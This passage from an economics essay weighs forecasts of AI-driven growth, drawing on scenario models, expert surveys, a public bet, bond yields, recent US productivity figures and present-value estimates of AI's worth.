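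AI could also raise growth by doing research. In the theory of ideas set out earlier, long-run growth equals λ / β times the growth in the number of researchers, and population growth does not limit the number of AI researchers. If their number grew by 30 percent a year and λ / β were one third, output per person would grow by 10 percent a year from ideas alone. This would restore the old loop between output and population, except that higher output would pay for more computers instead of supporting more children.

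Growth might take off well before full automation. *AI and Explosive Growth Redux*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes results from its GATE model. With the model's standard settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI performs only 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year, Epoch AI's threshold for "explosive", requires AI to perform about 50 to 70 percent of those tasks.

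A growth rate this high could be temporary. In the table above, making a third of the economy infinitely productive raises output by at most 78 percent if σ is 0.3, which is about three years of growth at 20 percent. To keep growing that fast, the economy has to keep automating new tasks or adding machines to those already automated, and the remaining tasks limit growth sooner if σ is low.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones and Tonetti, predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once people no longer perform the weak links. This is too strong, because an energy shortage could also hold back a fully automated economy, as Bayesian Investor accepts. But Jones and Tonetti's model also produces an explosion when machines take over every task, so the disagreement is mostly about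 when that will happen. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical human at general labour around 2030, and notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

Jones cites self-driving cars as a reason for caution about such dates. Robot cars completed a desert race in 2005, and more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving. This is only one example, and driving may be unusually slow to automate because mistakes can kill people. Still, a forecast of 30 percent growth depends on robots spreading through construction, care and transport within about a decade of becoming good enough.

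### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) assumes three paths for AI to 2030 and calculates the consequences of each. It does not predict when AI will gain particular abilities. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI, but it attaches no probabilities to the scenarios. The upper half of the table gives the main assumptions and the lower half gives the results.

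| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
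| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all tasks that AI performs: 4 percent in the modest scenario and 30 percent in the extreme one. The difference in this share explains more of the gap than the productivity gain per task does. All three scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026, about 1.4 percent of tasks, and diverge almost entirely after 2027, so current data can't show which one is under way.

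The TFP gain approximately follows the formula that Acemoglu used. In the substantial scenario it is 3.1 percent by 2030, or about half a percentage point a year on average since 2024, less than Aghion and Bunel's 0.68. Yet GDP growth in the final year is 3.4 points above normal, because much of the TFP gain arrives at the end and because investors build more data centres and other capital.

That investment response is one of the least certain parts of the model. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than it would have been. If investors respond only a third as strongly to higher returns, the gain in GDP falls from 32 to 21 percent. If they supply unlimited capital at today's return, the gain rises to 43 percent.

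Faster research contributes little. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent higher in 2030 than it would have been without AI. Research spending rises with GDP, by about 32 percent, but physical tasks such as laboratory work still slow research down, and the benefits take decades to build up. Korinek and colleagues call this effect "likely a lower bound", because new ideas do not improve AI itself in their model.

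The 15 percent growth in the extreme scenario comes almost entirely from AI spreading quickly through existing work, and it is the fast phase of a level effect. In the model, AI can perform only cognitive tasks, which make up 62 percent of human work. Once AI performed all of them, growth from its further spread would end. The projections stop at 2030, largely because the model leaves out robots, so they are not a basis for extrapolating growth beyond that year.

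### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They write that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits, and that an ordinary textbook model produces explosive growth with reasonable-looking numbers. Their doubt comes from the five assumptions behind such models, all of which have to hold, rather than from the historical trend.

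One condition for AI to change the trend is fast automation across the whole economy. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI performs only about 1.4 percent of tasks today. The strongest counterargument is Epoch AI's result that, in its GATE model, automating 30 percent of tasks is enough for growth above 20 percent. Even so, going from 1.4 to 30 percent within a few years would be much faster than the spread of electricity or computers.

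These models also assume that people keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce. A sector that grows by 30 percent a year adds 9 points to total growth if it makes up 30 percent of spending, but only 3 points if its share falls to 10 percent. Computers' share of spending fell in this way. Moll and Imas expect money to shift towards messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and services where customers want a human being. The counterargument is that automation can keep reaching new sectors as the old ones' share of spending shrinks. Capital's share of American business income rose from 35 percent in 1950 to 42 percent in 2023, even though machines kept getting cheaper, because they took on more tasks. I find the assumption of continued heavy spending the hardest to defend over a long period, since it requires machines to replace people even where customers would pay for a human.

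Someone also has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest enough to produce it. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, total labour income barely changes, so nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital. If those owners neither spent nor invested it, firms couldn't sell everything they produced. But investment also creates demand, and a boom in building data centres and robots could absorb a great deal of output. Korinek and colleagues leave weak demand out of their model, so their result can't show whether demand would keep up with output.

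The security assumption is that AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value. A single attack that cost 5 percent of output would lower average growth over ten years by only about half a percentage point. To reduce growth from 15 to 5 percent, attacks would have to be frequent or make firms afraid to adopt AI quickly. Jones still sees reason to take the danger seriously, because breaking one weak link can do great damage at once, whereas the large benefits of AI arrive only after machines take over most of the weak links.

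The last of the five assumptions is that AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively. Research adds very little to growth in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, which supports the sceptics, but the model by design omits the feedback that could make this effect large. The same paper weakens the claim that all five assumptions are necessary, because its extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth with hardly any help from research and no automation of physical work. Rapid automation of office work may be enough for one or two years of double-digit growth. A decade at 15 percent would quadruple output, which probably requires research and physical work to speed up too.

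Moll and Imas suggest thinking about levels before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, and one that grows by 16.6 percent becomes ten times as large. They think most people would find even a doubling dramatic, and consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. (They have also bet money against very fast growth.)

The exercise is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it still depends on the historical trend, because a doubling seems dramatic to people whose incomes have grown by about a third every 15 years. China's output per person grew by 9.7 percent a year in the 2000s, a rate that quadruples income in 15 years. In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu argues that such episodes are a precedent for double-digit growth. They are a weak precedent for the United States, because countries that are catching up can copy existing technology.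 They do show that people can build factories, homes and power stations at that pace.

### How each model uses the 2 percent trend

None of these models simply extends the historical line, but some still depend on it.

| Model | Role of the trend |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu; Aghion and Bunel | Neither baseline nor calibration target. The formula uses current spending shares and gives only the gain from AI. |
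| Jones and Tonetti | Calibration target, through growth and automation since 1950, and also the line for comparing future incomes. |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Neither. The Industrial Revolution serves as the historical comparison. |
| Epoch AI | Neither in the result above, which depends on the share of tasks that AI performs. |
| Korinek and colleagues | Baseline. Total GDP grows by 2 percent a year without AI. |
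| Moll and Imas | Neither. Current growth of about 2 percent is only the starting point. |

The baseline in Korinek and colleagues' paper is slightly lower than the familiar trend. Its 2 percent growth rate is for total GDP and includes labour-force growth of 0.33 percent, so output per worker grows by 1.67 percent. Changing the baseline would change GDP in every scenario but would barely affect the percentage gaps between scenarios.

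An error in the trend would matter more to anyone trying to measure AI's effect afterwards. In the modest scenario, AI adds 1.6 percent to GDP by 2030. Without AI, GDP would rise by the same extra amount if growth were 0.4 percentage points a year higher than expected for four years. Ordinary fluctuations are larger than that, so an economist in 2030 could not use GDP alone to distinguish the modest scenario from one in which AI did nothing. No plausible error in the trend could account for the extra 32 percent in the extreme scenario.

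## Surveys, bets, markets and the latest productivity figures

Most models of AI and growth do not include probabilities for their scenarios. Surveys, bets and bond prices give some idea of how likely people think fast growth is, and the latest economic data show whether it has started.

### What five groups expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared the forecasts of 69 economists, 27 AI company employees, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The study ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and participants took eight hours on average to complete the survey. The Chicago Fed published it in March 2026, in collaboration with the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities.

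Participants forecast average yearly growth in total American GDP for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. They then repeated the forecasts for three scenarios, in which AI progress up to 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The scenarios cover what AI can do but not how widely firms use it. The table gives median forecasts, with the two AI groups combined as "AI experts".

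| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The study's abstract gives 2.5 percent for every group, although the detailed results put the public at 2.4. These figures are for total GDP. If the population grows 0.3 to 0.7 percent a year, 2.5 percent growth means output per person grows about 1.8 to 2.2 percent, which is the old trend. Total growth of 2.5 percent is still more than most official and private forecasters expect. Eight of the nine forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison put growth for 2025–2029 between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, and the two that extend to the late 2040s put it at 1.3 and 1.6 percent.

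Economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 14 percent on average, superforecasters 12.6 percent and the public 18.1 percent. Even assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 percent in the late 2040s, with a typical range of 1 to 7 percent. That is far below the double-digit growth in some of the models. The economists most often attributed their caution to the slow spread of earlier technologies such as electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

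Many of the economists were partly extrapolating from historical growth rates, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the trend will continue.

Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree mostly about how much a very capable AI would change the economy, not how soon such an AI will exist. Further AI breakthroughs would therefore settle less of the disagreement than one might expect.

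Only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than the economists invited. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, which made little difference. Only two of the economists came from the group of well-known names, such as Nobel laureates.

The study also collected its answers in a single round, before most of the AI progress of 2026. A separate project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys experts every month for three years, so it is better suited to tracking changes of opinion.

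### A bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026, five people bet on whether American output per person will rise by at least 15 percent within a single year before the end of 2033. The written terms, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), list three separate bets at the same odds.

| Bets on fast growth | Stake | Bets against | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
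| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

MacAskill is a philosopher, and Moll is Imas's co-author in doubting double-digit growth. Imas is not a party to these bets.

*AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (EconoTimes, November 2026) describes different terms. It cites the economist Arnold Kling, who says that Moll stands to lose $80,000 or win $20,000, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is also betting on fast growth and the economist Robin Hanson against it. Neither Patel nor Hanson appears in the August document. The odds are the same, so a further bet may have followed, but the written terms confirm only the stakes in the table.

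The fast-growth side wins if official real GDP per person in any quarter is at least 15 percent above the highest quarterly figure recorded up to a year before that quarter. At 2 percent growth a year, a 15 percent rise takes about seven years.

Measuring growth from the previous peak excludes recoveries from recessions. If output per person falls from 100 to 90 in a slump and reaches 104 a year later, it has grown by almost 16 percent in that year. But it is only 4 percent above its peak, so the fast-growth side does not win the bet.

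The test also requires growth to rise very suddenly. If output per person grew by 10 percent a year from 2027 to 2033, it would almost double, and the fast-growth side would still lose. The outcome would be close even in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, where total GDP grows by 15.4 percent in 2030, or about 15 percent per person. A win for Moll and Ho would therefore not show that growth had stayed on its old trend.

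At odds of 4 to 1, each side breaks even on average if the probability of fast growth is 20 percent. Someone who cares only about the expected payout should bet on fast growth if they think the probability is higher than that, and against it if they think it is lower. The odds do not show how far either side's estimate is from 20 percent. Ho might think the chance is 1 percent or 15 percent, and nobody involved has to believe it is 20 percent.

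Even these limits are uncertain, because money may be worth less to people in a much richer world. If a dollar is worth m times as much to a bettor after explosive growth as it would be otherwise, the break-even probability is

p = 1 / (1 + 4 × m)

If m is one half, p rises to one third, so someone who thought the chance of fast growth was 30 percent could sensibly bet against it. For MacAskill, m might be above 1, because any winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, and these risks might be more urgent after explosive growth.

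The payouts are adjusted for inflation and neither side has to set money aside, so the long wait matters less than in an ordinary investment. But the bettors rely on one another to pay, and they may also value publicity or being seen to stand by their views. The bet is good evidence of sincere disagreement, and Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, which sides with Moll, concludes the same. It is poor evidence about the probability itself because it reflects the views of five self-selected people rather than a market.

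### What long-term interest rates imply

The bond market reflects the decisions of far more people. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if investors expect AI to speed up growth dramatically. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up.

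A standard formula, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, expresses this as

r = ρ + γ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, ρ measures impatience, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, r is 3 percent when g is 2 percent. If people were certain that g would be 15 percent, r would be about 16 percent.

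Investors are not certain that fast growth will happen, so the yield depends on the probability they give it. The next table applies the same assumptions to a ten-year inflation-linked bond. Consumption grows by 2 percent a year unless growth jumps to 15 percent a year, for either one year or all ten.

| Probability of the burst | Yield if it lasts one year | Yield if it lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|
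| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 3.6% | 7.5% |
| 100% | 4.3% | 16.2% |

A 20 percent chance of a single year like the one in the bet would raise the yield by only about a quarter of a percentage point, too little to notice among other movements in interest rates. Bond yields are therefore more informative about long periods of explosive growth than about a single year. Chow and colleagues consider even faster growth, with world GDP rising by more than 30 percent a year.

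Expected extinction would also raise interest rates, because people who do not expect to survive have no reason to save. High rates alone could not show whether investors feared disaster or expected prosperity, but low rates would suggest that they expected neither. Share prices are harder to interpret, because faster growth should increase profits but higher interest rates reduce what future profits are worth today.

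Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Higher real yields tended to precede faster GDP growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The longest series, Britain's, starts in 1985, so it contains very few separate 20-year periods. Chow and colleagues also found a similar link using changes in forecasters' growth expectations, and using survey-based estimates of real rates in 89 countries.

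At the end of 2025, ten-year inflation-linked US Treasury bonds yielded a little under 2 percent, and 30-year bonds around 2.5 percent. The ten-year yield had been about −1 percent in late 2021. Most of the rise came before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, while the Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight inflation. If investors thought a decade of explosive growth was likely, the formula implies that yields would be far more than one or two percentage points higher than they are.

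Critics can object to this inference in several ways. Investors may be wrong about AI, and anyone who bets against them with long-term bonds may have to wait years to profit. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI may save more, which lowers interest rates even if total output is about to rise sharply. The formula also depends on consumption, so rates would rise less if most of the extra output went into data centres and robots.

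An economist quoted in the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) points out that technology accounts for about 15 percent of American output but only 7 percent of consumption, so growth concentrated in that sector may have less effect on interest rates. Borrowing to build data centres pushes rates up whether or not AI makes the economy more productive, though weaker housing investment has offset much of that pressure so far.

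These objections weaken the evidence from low yields, but it still counts against the idea that most investors expect explosive growth soon. Low yields are little help in judging whether there is a 20 percent chance of it.

### The latest output and productivity figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports in its revised figures that output per hour at US nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest rise since 2020. Over a full year, the increase was a more ordinary 2.4 percent.

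| Period | Yearly growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |

Productivity growth has returned to about its postwar average after a slow decade, but the improvement is uneven. Output per hour in manufacturing has grown by only 0.3 percent a year since 2019.

Quarterly figures are too unreliable to show a new trend. The first estimate of productivity growth in the third quarter was 3.6 percent, and the revised estimate was 1.3 points higher. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put annualised growth in total output at 3.4 percent, and its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised that to 4.3 percent. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows that quarterly growth has been as low as 0.1 percent since the start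 of 2025. The latest revision would raise growth in output per person over the past year from 1.8 to about 2.0 percent, in line with the long-run trend.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff paper 2026-074, that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far. They attribute the recent pickup mostly to causes that predate generative AI, and note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They still think large and lasting productivity effects are likely. The paper came out in November, but they did most of the analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.

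The clearest sign that generative AI is affecting productivity comes from the information sector, which includes software and publishing. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. But if a sector produces 6 percent of output and its productivity grows 5 percentage points faster than before, total productivity growth rises by only 0.3 percentage points.

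Evidence from a wider group of industries is weaker. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) compares industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed industries, which include information, finance and professional services, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly consistent over time. A gap that existed before generative AI is not evidence of its effect unless it has since widened, and even then there could be other causes.

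*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American firms and found that measured productivity gains were smaller than the gains executives perceived. The reported gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, not from lower costs. Some of the difference may be executives' optimism, and some may be real improvements that statistics have not yet captured.

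### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP before anyone uses it productively, because a new data centre counts as investment when a company builds and equips it, even if it later stands idle. Using AI raises GDP by helping people produce more or better goods and services with the same hours of work. In the long run, only this second effect can justify the cost of the buildings and chips.

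The Minneapolis Fed reports that capital spending on construction and equipment by the five biggest investors in AI data centres was $200 billion in 2024 and could approach $1 trillion by 2027. Total private investment in the United States is about $5.5 trillion a year.

AI investment adds less to American GDP than companies spend because the United States imports much of the equipment. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $60 million of that goes on imported chips, American GDP rises by $40 million. Soto and colleagues estimate that AI-related investment contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, but that imports offset much of the contribution in some quarters.

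EconoTimes repeats a press estimate that AI-related capital spending added 1.39 percentage points to American growth in the year to September 2026, when total growth was a little over 2 percent. Even if the estimate is right and already excludes imports, it doesn't show that the economy would hardly have grown without AI, because some of the same workers, materials and money would have gone into other projects. According to the Minneapolis Fed, private investment as a share of GDP has been roughly flat since 2018, because housing and some other construction have shrunk as data centres have grown.

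Construction also has only a level effect. If companies spend $1 trillion on data centres every year, the spending adds to growth only in the first year, and it has to keep rising to keep adding to growth. Anyone who extends the growth rate of a building boom into the future therefore assumes that investment will take an ever larger share of output, or that the use of AI will replace it as the source of growth.

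Labour productivity figures do not fully separate the two effects, because they include the output of data centres and of the firms that make their equipment. Comparing industries that use AI with those that do not is a better way to isolate the effect of using it.

### How long a new trend takes to show

Earlier calculations gave the time for a change in growth to reach two standard errors. But that is only the point at which a real change has about an even chance of passing the test, since bad luck can hide it. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, the number of years needed is about

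years = (2.8 × σ / d)²

where σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth and d is the lasting change in the growth rate. The table uses the postwar standard deviations given earlier, 2.4 points for output per person and, for labour productivity, the 1.5 points measured for TFP. It assumes that the old trend is known exactly and that each year's noise is independent.

| Lasting rise in yearly growth | Years needed, labour productivity | Years needed, output per person |
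|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 196 | 502 |
| 0.5 points | 71 | 181 |
| 1 point | 18 | 45 |
| 3 points | 2 | 5 |

Wynne and Derr's assumed boost of 0.3 percentage points would last only ten years, so growth data could never reliably confirm it. A lasting rise of 3 points would be obvious within a few years. With less than four years of data since ChatGPT's launch, AI would have had to raise yearly productivity growth by about 1.5 points for the increase to be detectable at two standard errors.

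The earlier trend is uncertain too. Productivity has grown by 0.8 points a year more since late 2019 than it did from 2007 to 2019. By the same reasoning as in Müller and Watson's formula, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(1/6.75 + 1/12), or 0.72 points, where 6.75 and 12 are the lengths of the two periods in years. The difference is only 1.1 standard errors. Even if growth continued at 2.3 percent forever, the difference would never reach two standard errors, because 12 years are too few to measure the earlier rate precisely. A longer comparison period would reduce the uncertainty, but it would also change the rate being compared, and growth since late 2019 has been barely faster than the average since 1947.

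Booms and slumps that last several years would further delay detection. Comparing industries could speed it up, because recessions and changes in interest rates affect many industries at once, so their effects partly cancel out in the comparison. If the gap in productivity growth between heavy and light users of AI normally varied by 1 point from year to year, a lasting one-point increase in it would take about eight years to detect, compared with 18 for productivity as a whole.

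## Turning a growth curve into a dollar value

Putting a present value on a technology requires a discount rate as well as a counterfactual path. At a discount rate of 4 percent, $104 a year from now is worth $100 today.

### The present-value formula

Measured in output, a technology's value is the gap between output with it and output without it, discounted and added up over every future year t:

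value = sum of (output with − output without) / (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate after inflation. The sum simplifies for a pure level effect. Suppose a technology permanently raises total output by a fraction x, starting next year. If output without it would be Y next year and then grow at a rate g, the first gap is x × Y and later gaps grow at the rate g. Discounting shrinks them at the rate r, so the total is

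value = x × Y / (r − g)

American output was about $30.6 trillion a year in mid-2025, so a permanent 1 percent increase would add $306 billion in the first year. With g at 2 percent, that increase is worth $15.3 trillion at a discount rate of 4 percent and $30.6 trillion at 3 percent. Output had reached $33.0 trillion by the third quarter of 2026, according to Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, which republishes the official series. Using that figure would raise both values by 8 percent.

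| Discount rate | Value if g is 1.5% | Value if g is 2% | Share from gains over 50 years away (g = 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $30.6 trillion | $61.2 trillion | 78% |
| 3% | $20.4 trillion | $30.6 trillion | 61% |
| 4% | $12.2 trillion | $15.3 trillion | 38% |
| 5% | $8.7 trillion | $10.2 trillion | 23% |
| 7% | $5.6 trillion | $6.1 trillion | 9% |

The same 1 percent gain is worth ten times as much at a discount rate of 2.5 percent as at 7 percent. At low discount rates, most of the value comes from years that no economic forecast covers, and adding half a percentage point to the growth rate can double the estimated value.

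If r equals g, every future year's gain counts as much as the first and the sum is infinite. If r is below g, the sum is still infinite, but the formula gives a negative number. The formula therefore gives no usable answer when r is the recent yield on ten-year inflation-linked Treasury bonds, just under 2 percent, and g is the historical trend. Stopping the sum after a fixed number of years, or letting the gain fade, solves the problem, but either choice is a guess about the distant future.

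The discount rate r and the growth rate g also tend to move together, as in the Ramsey formula, r = ρ + γ × g, where ρ is the rate of pure time preference and γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, r − g equals ρ, and the valuation doesn't depend on growth. Someone who raises g to 10 percent because of AI but leaves r at 4 percent will calculate an infinite value for any benefit that grows at rate g forever.

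### A large gain with an unchanged trend

The formula treats x as known, but x depends on how output would have grown without the technology. Suppose American output keeps growing by 2 percent a year, but would have grown by 1.5 percent without the technology. After 25 years, output is 1.64 times today's level instead of 1.45 times. The gap is 19 percent of today's output, or $5.8 trillion a year, even though the observed growth rate never changed.

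The present value also depends on what would have happened after those 25 years.

| Growth without the technology | Value at 4% | Value at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, counting only the first 25 years | $34 trillion | $40 trillion |
| 1.5% for 25 years, then 2% | $145 trillion | $323 trillion |
| 1.5% for ever | $318 trillion | $1,051 trillion |

All three rows describe the same first 25 years. An economist who knew the counterfactual for that period could still be wrong about the total by a factor of nine at a 4 percent discount rate, and by more at 3 percent. A figure for one year, such as the trillion dollars for 2050 that Moneywise read off the Dallas Fed chart, avoids this problem but isn't a present value.

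### Clancy's trillion dollars for one faster year

In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (April 2026), Matt Clancy of the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) values a much smaller change. In the example, growth in American output per person rises from 2 percent to 2.1 percent for one year, then returns to 2 percent.

Output per person is about $90,000 a year, so an extra 0.1 percent is $90 per person, or $30.6 billion a year for 340 million people. The average American is about 40 and might retire at 65, so Clancy counts 25 years of the extra income, which gives $765 billion.

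The rest of the value comes from better health. American life expectancy has risen by about 0.1 years per year for decades, and Clancy assumes that medical progress is the main cause. If growth is 2.1 percent instead of 2 percent, progress is 5 percent faster, so life expectancy rises by an extra 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. The US health department values a year of life at between $282,000 and $1.5 million. At the lower figure, the extra days are worth $1,410 per person and $479 billion in total. The income and health gains together are worth about $1.2 trillion.

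Clancy notes that the estimate ignores population change and people not yet born, leaves out discounting, and holds the gain at $90 although it would grow with the economy. Leaving out growth and future people makes the income figure too low, while leaving out discounting makes it too high. Multiplying the first year's gain by 25 is the same as setting r − g to 4 percent in the present-value formula, which is cautious compared with the examples above.

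Coefficient Giving's online calculator, *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), is a fuller version that projects both paths over 300 years. It defines the value of progress as the cash that would leave people equally well off today if they had to go without it. Clancy explains in *What is progress worth?* that this is the size of a fund that could pay everyone affected, year by year, while earning a market rate of interest. The default settings also give $1.2 trillion. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both versions assume that the economy never gives back the extra 0.1 percent, which is the most important assumption for the income part.

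This is the old question of whether a shock to output is permanent. The next table shows the value of the income part under different answers. "Fades" means the percentage gap between the two paths shrinks each year.

| Extra income | Discount rate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $90 a year for 25 years (Clancy) | None | $765 billion |
| Permanent and growing with the economy | 3% | $3.1 trillion |
| Permanent and growing with the economy | 4% | $1.5 trillion |
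| Fades by 3% a year | 4% | $600 billion |
| Fades by 20% a year | 4% | $140 billion |

Semi-endogenous growth theory implies a fade of 3 percent a year when β is 3 and ideas grow by 1 percent a year. Researchers who make some discoveries early are left with harder ones, so the path without the boost slowly catches up. A fade of 20 percent a year matches the trend-stationary model with ρ at 0.8. The income part of the value shrinks much less with the 3 percent fade than with the 20 percent fade.

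The health part depends mostly on the dollar value placed on a year of life. At the top of the official range for that value, the health part would be $2.6 trillion, more than twice Clancy's whole estimate. It also depends on timing, because most people would get their extra 1.8 days at the end of their lives. If that is 40 years away on average, discounting at 4 percent cuts the health part from $479 billion to about $100 billion, though people will probably value a year of life more highly by then if they are richer.

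Clancy's example assumes only one year of faster growth, so it avoids a common objection to arguments for growth, that no policy can raise the growth rate for centuries. But it also assumes that the boost happens. It therefore gives the most anyone should pay for a policy with this effect, and doesn't show that any particular policy would have it.

In June 2026 the AI policy writer Séb Krier used Clancy's estimate to argue against pausing AI development. Krier accepts that a pause might sometimes make sense, but thinks it would need strong evidence because of the lost income, continuing poverty and deaths from delayed medical advances. Whether Clancy's arithmetic applies to a pause depends on how the pause would affect later growth. If AI has a level effect, a one-year pause postpones the gain, and output eventually reaches the same path. For a technology that raises output by 1 percent,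 the loss is one year's gain, about $300 billion, not the full $15.3 trillion. The lost output would be permanent only if the economy never made up the missing year of progress, but the deaths during the delay would be permanent in either case.

### Russell's $13.5 quadrillion

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, puts the value of general-purpose AI, which could quickly learn to do any task that people do well, at $13.5 quadrillion. A quadrillion is a thousand trillion. Russell supposes that such AI could give everyone on Earth the living standard of someone at the 88th percentile in the United States, a level chosen "somewhat arbitrarily". World output would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. With a discount rate of 5 percent, the sum is

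(750 − 76) / 0.05 = 13,480 trillion dollars

This is the present-value formula with g set to zero. The whole gain arrives at once, and output then stays flat on both paths. Russell also estimates the value at $9.4 quadrillion if the technology takes ten years to phase in and $6.8 quadrillion if it takes twenty. Even the twenty-year case requires world output to grow by about 12 percent a year for two decades.

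Assuming no growth affects the value less than one might expect. If output without AI grew by 2 percent a year until it caught up with output with AI, which would take about 116 years, the value would fall only to $12.5 quadrillion. If output grew by 2 percent a year on both paths, the value would rise to $22.5 quadrillion.

Russell's figure depends mostly on the tenfold rise in output. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario raises American GDP by 32 percent by 2030. Applying that percentage to world output in Russell's formula gives $0.5 quadrillion, a twenty-seventh of his figure. Russell argues that the tenfold rise needs no revolutionary inventions, because AI could apply existing technology everywhere without large numbers of human specialists. The growth record can't confirm this claim, which is about what machines will be able to do and how fast they will spread. The last tenfold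 rise in world output per person took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010.

The meaning of such a large dollar sum is also unclear. With the same discount rate and no growth, all the world's future output without AI is worth $1.5 quadrillion, so nobody could pay $13.5 quadrillion for the technology. The calculation values the extra goods at today's prices, but prices would change a lot if output rose tenfold. Russell expects land, human attention and perhaps raw materials to become relatively more expensive, and warns that companies, elites or countries might hoard the benefits.

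Russell was already using the $13.5 quadrillion figure in slides from 2020. By December 2025 he was using $15 quadrillion, according to Shortform's podcast summary *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). Dividing the full $750 trillion by 0.05, without subtracting current output, gives exactly $15 quadrillion, though Russell may instead have rounded up or updated the inputs.

### A quadrillion dollars of disagreement

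In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Anton Shenk (2026), a researcher at the think tank RAND, compares published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade. They range from 0.1 to 30 percent, and Shenk estimates the gap between them by 2035 at nearly a quadrillion dollars.

That appears to be a ten-year total, not a gap in yearly output. Suppose American output is $31.5 trillion in 2026, its level at the end of 2025, and then grows by either 30 or 2.1 percent a year. By 2035 the two paths are about $300 trillion a year apart, and the gaps from 2026 to 2035 add up to $995 trillion. The world now produces more than $110 trillion a year, so this total is closer to nine years of current world output, although Shenk says it exceeds ten.

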